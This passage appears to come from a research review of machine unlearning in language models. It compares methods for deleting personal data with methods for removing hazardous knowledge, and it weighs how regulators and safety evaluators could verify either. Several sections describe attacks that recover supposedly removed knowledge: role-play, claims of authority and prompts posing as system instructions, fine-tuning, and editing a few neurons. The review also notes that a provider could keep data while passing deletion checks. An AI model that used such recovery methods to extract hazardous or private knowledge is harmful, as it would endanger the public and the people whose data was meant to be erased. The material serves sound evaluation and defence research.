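GradDiff comes last in one ranking and first in the other because it removes far more than retraining would. The retrained reference scores only 0.31 on forgetting, so perfect deletion would score 0.31 too. SimNPO almost matches that score, while GradDiff's excess removal ruins its privacy score. A safety team that cares little about resembling a retrained model would probably find the last column more relevant, although TOFU contains nothing dangerous and the column is only a rough proxy for removing capabilities.

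The tuning may have exaggerated the difference. Dorna and colleagues chose the settings by forgetting and utility alone, reasoning that a real developer wouldn't have the retrained model that the privacy score requires. This rewards settings that forget too much, so some of the methods with poor privacy scores might do better if tuned for privacy. But a real company would face the same difficulty, and Dorna and colleagues themselves conclude that the ranking is sensitive to the scoring rule.

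Studies that test methods on both the privacy benchmarks and WMDP often change something else at the same time. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced SimNPO, compared it with NPO, gradient ascent and GradDiff on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, but added a different specialist method to the comparison on each. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method had the best overall score of the unlearning methods on both TOFU and WMDP. However, the TOFU test used a 1-billion-parameter model and the WMDP test a 7-billion-parameter model, and only two of the competing methods appear in both comparisons. The scores also differ, since the TOFU score includes agreement with a model trained without the forget set, while the WMDP score rewards getting close to random guessing. The result is good evidence that one family of methods can be adapted to both aims, with a different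 target for each.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) used the OpenUnlearning set-up for all three benchmarks but still needed three different base models. It also split the text into pieces of 2,048 tokens for MUSE and 512 for WMDP. WMDP is the only one of the three that tests knowledge from pretraining, and a fact learned recently from a few thousand examples may well be easier to remove than one that appeared many times in the pretraining data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) chose WMDP as its main benchmark for this reason.

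Some methods that work on one benchmark can't be used on another. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) left four of its TOFU methods out of its WMDP tests, including the one that trains a model to say "I don't know", because they need a forget set of questions and answers and WMDP supplies ordinary documents. Tests have similar limits. Dorna and colleagues note that MUSE's knowledge test expects short answers, often a single word. On TOFU's longer answers, a word-overlap score may mostly reflect stock phrasing.

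Even within privacy and copyright, a method's lead on one benchmark can shrink on another. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) reports that its method consistently beats all others on TOFU but only "performs competitively" on the MUSE news articles. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of benchmark significantly influences how researchers evaluate a method, and that no benchmark is inherently better than the rest.

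### OBLIVIATE: one loss for three purposes

The closest thing to a direct test of the strict reading comes from Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*. They used one method for copyright, privacy and hazardous knowledge, testing it on Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP, with the same learning rate and the same weights throughout:

J = L_forget + 0.2 L_distillation + 0.7 L_world fact.

For the forgetting term, GPT-4o picks out words from the unwanted documents, such as names, places and events. The term sets the probability of those words to zero in a copy of the model's predictions and trains the model to match the copy. The distillation term keeps the model's writing fluent by matching it to teacher models trained on similar documents and on documents in other styles. The last term preserves general knowledge by keeping the model's predictions on Wikipedia text close to the original ones.

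On Harry Potter, accuracy on four-option questions fell from 37.6% to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.4% to 45.6%. The next table compares the method with rivals that the team ran on both of the other benchmarks, TOFU (using a version of Llama 2) and WMDP (using Zephyr-7B). Successful unlearning would lower biology accuracy to about 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

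| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | – | – | 64.4 | 58.5 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 62.4 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 63.7 | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| NPO | 0.85 | 1.2 | 63.5 | 57.9 |
| NPO + retained training | 0.21 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.94 | 62.4 | 26.9 | 56.1 |

NPO with training on retained data forgot TOFU's invented authors fairly well and kept the model's other abilities, but it removed almost nothing on WMDP. Gradient ascent failed on TOFU and succeeded on WMDP only by reducing the model to guessing on every subject. Better settings might have improved both methods' results. The results also changed with the base model. RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score to 30.5% and its MMLU score by one point, but on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters it lowered the biology score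 only from 71.2% to 49.4%, and MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. A method that needs adjusting for each model probably also needs adjusting for each purpose.

OBLIVIATE did well in every column, which is impressive for one set of weights, but it does worse on small requests. The TOFU result in the table is for forgetting 10% of the authors, or 400 questions. Forget quality fell to 0.004 when the forget set was 5%, and to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ when it was 1%, or 40 questions about two authors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited effect on small datasets and suggest adapting it. An individual's erasure request will usually involve a small dataset, whereas a safety team can collect as many virology papers as it likes. Adapting the method for small requests would also mean giving up the single configuration.

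A second problem is that Xu and colleagues treat higher values as better on several measures of how unfamiliar the forgotten text is to the model, which they report to show that the method resists membership inference. One of these measures is perplexity, which rises as a text becomes harder for the model to predict. The TOFU model trained without the forgotten authors had a perplexity of 38.7 on questions and answers about them, while OBLIVIATE's was about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. By the standard Lee and colleagues use in MUSE, this is extreme over-unlearning. An attacker who saw such a number could be almost certain that somebody had deliberately made the model forget that text.

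The same number would hardly worry a safety team, which has no need to hide that it removed virology from a model and may even announce it. So the single configuration suits hazardous knowledge better than privacy, even though its forget quality on TOFU is nearly perfect. Xu and colleagues also found that the method sometimes produced gibberish or blank answers to highly sensitive prompts. A safety team may tolerate this, but it would be an odd response to a question about a private person.

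### When the operator finds only some of the bad data

Removing poisoned training data has features of both legal compliance and hazard removal. Triantafillou and colleagues list it among the uses that researchers now call unlearning, along with erasing backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted by an attacker. The operator wants to remove particular examples that should never have been in the training data, as in a privacy request, but may not know where all of them are, as with hazardous knowledge.

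Suppose an attacker slips 200 doctored messages into a spam filter's training data so that it lets through any message containing a certain phrase. The operator finds 60 of them and deletes them with a perfect unlearning method, which leaves a filter equivalent to one trained with the other 140 still in the data. If 140 examples are enough to teach the trick, the attack still works even though the method did exactly what it was designed to do. The toxic-comment classifier described earlier gives some reason to expect this, since it hardly changed until most of the relevant examples were gone. Unlike those examples, poisoned ones are designed to have a strong effect, so fewer than 140 might be enough.

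If the operator has found all 200 messages, exact deletion solves the problem and a privacy team's tools are enough. If it has found only 60, it needs a method that generalises from those to the rest, as a safety team does. The same software could run both methods, but somebody would have to decide whether all the messages had been found. The check would also have to change, because a membership inference test on the 60 known messages does not show whether the trigger still works on a new one.

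### Which reading of "one method" do the results support?

The results most strongly support the looser reading. OpenUnlearning shows that privacy and safety researchers can use the same code and many of the same measures, and methods built on the common objective have been used on both the privacy benchmarks and WMDP. Lee and colleagues argue that three of their criteria (preserving utility, coping with large forget sets and coping with repeated requests) apply to every kind of unlearning, including the removal of harmful behaviour. Sharing tools saves money, particularly for a small company that couldn't afford two sets.

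The savings from a shared toolkit are limited because one team can't simply adopt the method that worked best for the other. Rankings change with the benchmark, the base model and whether privacy is counted. A privacy team would have to choose its own forgetting term, retained data, stopping point and forget set size, and these choices account for much of a method's performance.

There is much weaker support for the strict reading, in which the same algorithm with the same settings serves every purpose. OBLIVIATE is the best evidence for this reading, but it fails on the small forget sets that erasure requests usually involve. It is one team's method, tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might need different weights even for the same purpose.

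These comparisons don't support a single guarantee, because the benchmarks define success differently. Success on TOFU means matching a model that never saw the data, while on WMDP, which has no retrained model to match, it means scoring low on dangerous questions. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* reports that its method ranks first on both, but a regulator and a safety evaluator would still rely on different scores.

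## Can the same evidence convince a regulator and a safety evaluator?

Suppose the company with 1,000 documents about a dangerous technique says that it has deleted the complaining woman's five and that its model can no longer help anyone use the technique. To verify the deletion, a regulator can ask what the company did and whether the model now resembles one never trained on her documents. A safety evaluator will want to know whether skilled people have tried and failed to get the technique out of the model.

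### What a log can prove

The easiest compliance evidence to produce is a record of the procedure, listing the request, the files the company removed, the program it ran and the date. If the company retrained the model from scratch, an honest record is close to complete proof, because the removed files have no influence on a model trained without them. If it used a method that takes less compute, the record shows that it tried to remove their influence but not whether it succeeded.

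An inspector can't confirm a deletion from a model's parameters alone and also needs the training record. For example, a model that predicts the average of its training data, trained on 2, 4 and 6, stores a single parameter, 4. If someone asks the company to delete the 4 and it retrains on 2 and 6, the parameter is still 4. A company that ignored the request would have the same model, so the inspector can't tell from the parameter whether the 4 was ever in the data.

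In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that a company can prove to an auditor that it ran a particular algorithm, but not that its neural network's parameters are free of a given document. A network learns from small batches of examples, and two different batches can change its parameters in almost the same way. Someone could therefore construct a plausible training history that omits the document and ends at the same parameters. Marino and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to doubt that closeness to a retrained model is either necessary or sufficient for unlearning.

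The argument is about proving that a model lacks some information. Proving that a model has it is sometimes easy, since a model that recites the woman's phone number must have got it from somewhere, though perhaps not from her website. Researchers can read what a model knows directly from its parameters only on a very small scale. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this for two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They chose these networks because large models are far from interpretable.

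A record is also reliable only if the company is honest. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ways for a provider to keep the information and still pass both types of data owner's check that the paper examines. A regulator who suspects bad faith therefore needs access to the training files and the code, and perhaps the power to rerun part of the procedure.

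### Why certificates stop short of large models

A certificate limits how much anyone has to trust the result, because a theorem covers every model the procedure could produce. The usual starting point is a simple model whose error curve has the shape of a bowl. Let L_r(θ) be the error on the retained data when the parameter is θ, and let θ* be the parameter that the original training found. The company takes one step,

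θ′ = θ* − L_r′(θ*) / L_r″(θ*),

where L_r′ is the slope of the error and L_r″ is its curvature.

In another averaging example, the data are 2, 4 and 9, so θ* is 5. To forget the 9, the company uses the error on the other two numbers, (θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)². At 5 its slope is 8 and its curvature is 4, so the step gives 5 − 8/4 = 3, which is the average of 2 and 4. The answer is exact because the curvature is the same everywhere. When the curvature varies, the step lands slightly off. If the company knows how quickly the curvature can change, it can calculate how far off the step could be and add enough random noise to the parameters to hide the difference. This yields the (ε, δ) guarantee described earlier.

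A large language model breaks most of these conditions. Its error surface has many low points instead of one, so retraining could end in any of them and the theorem has no fixed target. Training usually stops before it reaches any of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full table of curvature values has 64 billion billion entries. Engineers can approximate the table, but a bound that allowed for all these errors would probably require enough noise to ruin the model. Shankar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about influence-based methods, which estimate how each training example shaped the parameters. These methods assume that a model responds roughly linearly to small changes, which doesn't strictly hold in deep networks.

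Even a perfect certificate would not help the safety evaluator much. It would show that the company's model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the woman's five documents, and the retrained model still answers 79% of the questions about the technique.

### Comparing with a retrained model

Without a certificate, the company can try to measure how close its model is to the retrained reference. The formal definition compares probabilities over many possible models, so a faithful measurement would require retraining many times. Marino and colleagues call this computationally infeasible at large scale and say that researchers instead use proxies such as accuracy, overlap with a reference text and privacy attacks.

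The TOFU benchmark's reference model takes little compute to train. But its forget quality score depends on a statistical test, and the smallest TOFU request covers only 40 questions. At that size, the test reaches the usual 5% significance level only when the cumulative distributions of the two models' scores differ by about 30 percentage points at some score. This evidence is therefore weakest for small erasure requests, the kind that individuals make.

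Yoon and colleagues find that other benchmarks are further from the retraining standard. MUSE compares privacy leakage with that of a retrained model, but treats lower recitation and knowledge scores as better, even though a retrained model might still give partly correct answers. RWKU, which tests whether a model has lost knowledge about real people and things, includes adversarial prompts and membership inference but no retrained reference model. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

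### Membership inference as proof

Deletion can be tested by running the same membership inference attack on the unlearned model and on a model retrained without the text, then comparing how often the attacker guesses "trained on it" for each. If the unlearning satisfies the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0, that guess is at most e^ε times as frequent for the unlearned model as for the retrained one. If the rates are 10% for the unlearned model and 1% for the retrained one, ε must be at least 2.3, and the company's guarantee was false if it promised a smaller ε with δ = 0.

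A failed attack doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because a better attack might succeed. An average score can also hide a successful attack on the person who complained. If an attack identifies 1% of the deleted records with certainty and can only guess about the rest, its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The EDPB's test of anonymity, however, has to hold for every person in the data.

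Unlearning can also overshoot, as the MUSE leakage scores showed, and leave a result that looks suspicious. *Compared to What?* (2026) used methods such as NPO and RMU to unlearn facts about 48 entities, then compared the unlearned models with three kinds of model whose history was known. Some had learned the facts, some had never learned them, and some had learned them and then had their answers suppressed. Every unlearned model gave the correct answer a much lower probability than a model that had never learned it. On Qwen3, the gap was 8 nats for RMU, which makes the answer about 3,000 times less likely, and 23 to 46 nats for NPO, which makes it at least about ten billion times less likely.

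This measurement flagged all the unlearned models, including some that appeared clean when tested with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals. A privacy auditor has reason to worry about such a model, because anyone who can read its probabilities may learn that somebody made it forget these people. A safety evaluator learns that somebody edited the model, but not whether it still contains the facts.

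### Trying to get the knowledge back

Safety evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that the knowledge is probably still there. They give testers a set amount of access and time and report what the testers recover. Shankar and colleagues distinguish testers who can only send prompts, testers who also know the model's design or the unlearning procedure, and testers who have full access to the model's parameters. Most published evaluations assume that attackers can only send prompts, which would be too weak a test for a model that anyone can download.

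If testers can recover information that was supposedly removed from a model, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that the removal failed. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, reports that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so the testers may have retaught it the answers. It also reports that results vary a lot from task to task.

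In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided counting re-taught facts as recovered by scoring recovery on facts withheld from the tester. Anything that came back must therefore have been in the model already or followed from what it still knew. For every method they tested, at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy returned. MATS, the research training programme to which Deeb belonged, warns in its summary of the work that evaluations that teach a model new facts and then make it forget them may overestimate how robust unlearning is, compared with evaluations on what the model learned in its original training.

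### The Microsoft study

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), a team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, used such newly taught facts in their experiments. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, they report fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with open parameters, on all 200 TOFU authors and then applying six unlearning methods to it. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) is a public account of the same work.

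Two of the methods steer the model by adding material to the prompt, without changing its parameters. They looked acceptable on their inventors' own measures, but their forget quality was 0.266 and 0.405 when the model had to forget two authors, and only about 0.001 and 0.006 when it had to forget 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore concentrated on the four methods that change the parameters, and tried to recover the answers to the 40 questions about two forgotten authors.

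A second language model that had not been trained on the invented authors wrote prompts in eight styles and revised them when they failed. The styles included asking the unlearned model to play a role, claiming authority and rewording the question. A third model, trained on the authors, scored 320 responses per method from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer each revealed. Scores above 0.2 counted as recoveries.

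| Method | Forget quality | Privacy leakage | Answers recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3 |

SimNPO scores best on both of the privacy auditor's measures, with almost perfect forget quality and leakage within the 5% that MUSE accepts. But it lowered recovery by only 12.8 points, so a safety evaluator would reject it. Of the published cases compared here, it is the clearest example of one model passing the compliance tests and failing the recovery test.

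The study shows less clearly what the model kept. The baseline of 87.5% comes from a model without unlearning, but judging deletion requires knowing how often a model that never saw the two authors would answer the same prompts correctly. SimNPO would have done nearly all that deletion requires if that model scored 70%, but very little if it scored 10%. In one example, Gupta and colleagues asked SimNPO's model where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. It answered Kuwait City, which counted as a complete leak, but a model that had never heard of him might well guess the same from his surname.

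The automated judge also made mistakes. One person who couldn't see its scores agreed with it on seven of ten responses. In two of the others, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real leak that scored 0.190. Across 1,280 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with word overlap with the true answers, but a wrong answer can also share many words with the right one.

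Recovery depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Questions with multiple-choice options recovered between 45% and 70% of the answers, while prompts that claimed authority or posed as system instructions recovered between 82.5% and 90%. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced only 33 responses out of 1,116 that crossed the threshold. This is weak reassurance, because the test measured word overlap and would miss a correct answer given in a different language from the reference.

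The results come from one small model and two invented authors, so they don't provide a general rate, but they are still a reason not to rely on forget quality alone. The MATS warning suggests that facts from the model's original training could be even harder to remove than these, which it had only recently learned.

### Fourteen of 23 models

A week before Microsoft's post, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They examined publicly available models that other researchers had tried to make forget the hazardous cybersecurity material behind the WMDP test, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

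Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) explains that the 23 models' accuracy on the 1,987 questions had dropped towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the models, the widely reported figure, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

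Shone and Dunlap found that the models had lost accuracy in two ways. The methods with the best scores on the standard test behaved like a backdoor. Certain artificial neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, and the added noise disrupted the answer. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage spread to other subjects. According to Inc. Russia, Shone and Dunlap could partly restore the lost knowledge by changing only a few dozen of some 460,000 neurons.

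*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. It separates the final part of a language model, which turns internal signals into words, from the layers that produce those signals. If the final part doesn't use the information in those signals, the output can contain almost none of it. But the amount of information in the signals has a lower limit that depends only on the earlier layers. Testing only the model's answers therefore can't establish that the knowledge is gone.

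The 14 models are strong evidence that a low WMDP score isn't enough. But a model never trained on hacking would also rank some correct answers first, because some wrong options are easy to spot, so the 14 should again be compared with such a model. Ranking an answer first is also much less than carrying out an attack, and Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether the models could help with one. The other nine models passed this one check, which doesn't show that they forgot the material.

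The study could be relevant to regulators because a company that has changed only how its model behaves hasn't shown that it has deleted a trade secret or someone's personal data. But the models in the study had unlearned a broad subject, and a customer's address that appeared once in the training files might be easier to remove, or the model might never have stored it.

### When nobody recovers anything

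Failed attempts to recover removed knowledge are the best evidence a safety team can hope for, but they have often been unreliable as proof. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning techniques on three model families in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. A simple change to the prompt brought one technique's model back to 57.3% accuracy, but RMU and TAR held up. They also found little evidence that the format of the models' answers concealed remaining knowledge.

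Other tests of RMU and TAR had different results. Deeb and Roger had already recovered knowledge after RMU, using more than prompts. In the Microsoft study, testers recovered more answers after RMU than after any other method, though those answers were facts about invented authors. Shone and Dunlap place TAR among the methods whose models seem to compute the answer and then suppress it. Jang and colleagues may still have reported their own tests correctly, because a failure to recover knowledge shows only what those testers could do with the access they had at the time.

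Running more attempts adds only limited assurance. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. But attackers search for an attempt that works, and can learn from everyone else's failures, rather than drawing at random from the tester's list. The bound therefore applies fairly well to ordinary users who stumble on a dangerous answer, but poorly to a determined group with the model's parameters.

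According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think a method that actually erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on today's tests, because that knowledge overlaps with other subjects and the model would lose some of those too. Developers who choose the method with the lowest hazard score and the smallest loss of general ability may therefore be choosing the one that hides hazardous knowledge best.

### Which test bears on which claim

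The table sets each kind of evidence against the two claims the company made. "The list" means the forget set that the company used.

| Evidence | Claim: the named examples have no influence | Claim: the ability is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the procedure | Strong after full retraining, weak after cheaper methods | Shows what the company targeted, but not what the model lost |
| Mathematical certificate | Strongest evidence, but rarely available for language models | Relevant only if the list includes everything that teaches the ability |
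| Comparison with a retrained model | Direct evidence, if the company can afford the reference | Relevant only if the reference never learned the ability |
| Membership inference | Success disproves deletion, failure gives limited support | Almost no bearing |
| Ordinary questions about the material | Meaningful only beside a retrained model's answers | Can show suppression |
| WMDP score | No bearing | A first check that can't separate hidden from lost knowledge |
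| Recovery test | Useful if a retrained model goes through the same test | Success is strong evidence against removal, failure counts only for that access and effort |
| Probes of internal signals | Can reveal text that the outputs conceal | Can reveal hidden knowledge, but a clean result isn't proof |

Even with perfect evidence, a model can meet one standard and fail the other. A model retrained without the woman's five documents passes every compliance test, since it is the reference for those tests, but fails the safety evaluator's. A model retrained without all 1,000 satisfies the safety evaluator, but a statistical comparison would reject the claim that only five documents were deleted.

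### One audit with two verdicts

Recovery tests can support a deletion claim if the auditor uses a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training pictures, after which the classifiers recognised about half of them. When the researchers trained these classifiers further on only the retained pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. The gap shows that those pictures still influenced the classifiers that had supposedly forgotten them, which a deletion claim denies. Without the control, the auditor could not rule out that the classifiers had learned to recognise the forgotten pictures from similar retained ones.

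A combined audit could run the same questions, privacy attacks and recovery attempts on the original model, the unlearned model and a suitable reference model. The regulator would compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data that had to be removed. The safety evaluator would compare it with one that never learned the hazardous ability, and would also set an absolute limit on what testers can recover, since even a model that never saw the documents might be too dangerous to release. Both could use the same testers, software, access arrangements and record of which model version was tested.

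For the largest models, nobody can afford either reference. Auditors could calibrate their tests on smaller models whose history they know, as *Compared to What?* did, and then use only the tests that give correct results there. They could also ask the company to plant invented people in its training data and later delete them. Both substitutes have weaknesses. For example, planted facts may behave differently from facts that appeared across the web, and a dishonest company could handle the planted records more carefully than real ones.

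The two sides also have conflicting rules about what to keep. An auditor needs the woman's documents to test whether a model remembers them, and needs the original model to measure how much unlearning achieved. Her request obliges the company to delete the documents and perhaps the original model, whereas a safety team has good reasons to keep an original model as a baseline. The company could run the privacy tests before it deletes her documents and keep only the scores. She could also supply her own copy of the documents if she later disputes the result.

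Timing and secrecy would differ too. A safety team can spend weeks testing a new model before release, but the company normally has a month to answer each erasure request and can't assemble a team of testers for every one. It could thoroughly test a random sample of deletions and rely on records for the rest. A regulator may have to explain its decision to the woman, while safety evaluators must keep some of their questions and every successful recovery method private.

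One audit could cover both legal compliance and hazard removal if it gave a separate verdict on each. Each verdict would have to specify the model version, the reference used for comparison, and the access the testers had. Both would also need a date, because the EDPB's test depends on the technology available to an attacker, and a new method of recovering unlearned information could overturn either verdict.

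## What would separate methods look like, and what would each side give up?

A company can use one method for erasure requests and another for hazardous knowledge. The method for erasure requests needs to be narrow and easy to repeat and document, while the method for hazardous knowledge needs to be broad and hold up under attack. Several of the best candidates change how the company trains the model, because editing a finished model doesn't meet either set of requirements very well.

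### Training in shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to delete data exactly without retraining everything. The company splits its training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between the models. The models answer questions by voting. When somebody asks for a record to be deleted, the company removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. The other models never saw the record, so the result is the same as retraining all of them without it.

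One of their test datasets has 250,000 shopping records. A company that trains a single model on all of them and then deletes one record has to retrain on the other 249,999. If it instead splits the records into 20 shards of 12,500 and trains a separate model on each, it retrains on only 12,499, about a twentieth as many.

Slicing saves a little more compute. The company divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 250 records. It trains on the first slice, saves a copy of the parameters, then adds the next slice and continues training, saving a copy after each stage. To delete a record from slice 30, it goes back to the copy it saved before adding that slice and retrains from there without the record. With R slices, it repeats on average a fraction 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training, which is 67.3% for 50 slices. More slices hardly help, because nearly every deletion affects the late stages,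 and those use the most data. With shards and slices together, one deletion takes about 1/30 of the compute of full retraining.

The saving shrinks as more requests arrive together. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the company can expect to retrain on N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K records, where N is the size of the dataset. With 20 shards, eight requests would require retraining on about 84,000 of the shopping records, a third of the dataset, and sixty would require retraining on 95%. In the experiment, which also used slices, handling eight requests was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

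Accuracy falls more on harder tasks because each model sees too few examples. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and the share of pictures with the right label among the classifier's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. On a smaller dataset with ten shards, starting from a network already trained on other pictures cut the accuracy loss to less than one point. But the shards then cover only the new data, so the company can't use them to delete anything learned from the original pictures.

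A language model with 20 shards would be 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and the company would have to run all of them for every answer. Bourtoule and colleagues expected few deletion requests, citing a rate of about one per million records. At that rate, a training set of a billion documents would get 1,000 requests, which would affect all 20 shards if handled in one batch. The company could put the people most likely to ask into small shards of their own, but Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this might make the model's predictions less fair.

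Shards also do little for a safety team. If the company had spread the 1,000 documents about the dangerous technique randomly across 20 shards, each would hold about 50, and removing the technique would mean retraining everything. The woman's five documents would fall into four or five shards, or into one if the company had grouped documents by author. A safety team would want them grouped by hazardous subject instead. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to make image networks forget a whole class, since an ordinary network needs complete retraining to do so. But every picture in such a dataset has a class label, and nobody has labelled the web by hazard.

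### Retraining later and filtering now

A company that can't train in shards can save its erasure requests for the next scheduled retraining, as Liu suggested. Each request then costs almost nothing extra, and the new model needs no certificate because it wasn't trained on the documents. But the company has to withdraw the old model and must not use it to train the new one. Developers commonly train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which could pass on the woman's phone number.

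Until then, the company can filter the old model's outputs, where the law accepts suppression. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* tested its external corrector on 20 successive requests, similar to the stream of small requests a privacy team faces. The corrector kept the model useful and leaked little throughout, whereas the model unlearned with NPO collapsed after a few requests. But the corrector looks up what it has to exclude, so the company presumably keeps a record of the facts it is supposed to be hiding.

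*A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) puts the correction inside the model. For each request, the company trains a small component called a gate, which learns to recognise that request's material. The model's internal signal h then becomes

h + c Σ g_j(h) φ(h),

where g_j is the gate for request j, φ is the change that suppresses the material, and c sets its strength. The company can train each gate independently, so the tenth request doesn't disturb the ninth. The method lowers c as requests accumulate, however, so it's unclear how much each gate would still do after the first thousand.

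### Leaving the hazardous text out

For safety, the simplest approach is to keep the model from ever learning the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text on dual-use biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their filter flagged any training document with at least two of these terms, and the strict version removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a classifier read the flagged documents in the final stage and let the harmless ones back in, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training,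 and the models lost no measurable ability outside biology.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology text. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so a well-funded group could run a much longer one.

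Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful topics, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology.

When the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer questions well, while models with circuit breaking mostly didn't. Neither defence, nor the two combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A company that controls access could take advantage of filtered models' ability to use supplied text, for example by giving approved virologists a database that the model can consult.

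They also tried teaching the models false biology, which didn't work and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. A general limitation is that the models were weak by current standards. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

A filter also has to recognise hazardous text, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling is expensive at scale. As larger models learn more from fewer examples, even a small amount of mislabelled hazardous text might be enough to teach a hazardous ability. And a company that discovers a new hazard after training has to filter the data and train again.

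### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs, needs far fewer labels. In an early experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that should also interest a privacy regulator, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

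When both models were trained on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the model that had never seen any. A blank model that had learned to copy the English-only model was about as slow as the English-only model itself. Matching the retrained reference's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone from the parameters, and an auditor who compares only outputs would miss the difference.

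This suggested that a developer could first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the unwanted ability, and then train a blank student model to copy the result. The student copies the teacher's visible behavior and so picks up little of the hidden ability. With three unlearning methods, Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distilled models relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some relearned it nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the unlearning method. On arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the sums it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for another method, and its student resisted relearning less well.

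Training a blank student costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its parameters θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise and β is its scale, and then distilled the original unlearned model into the damaged copy. The number α sets how much of the old model to destroy. A larger α gave more resistance but required more computing for the repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

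The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, which used the WMDP questions and a public model of 2 billion parameters. The method made relearning harder, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, equivalent to 0.015% of the model's original training data. A large developer that already distils its models for speed could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

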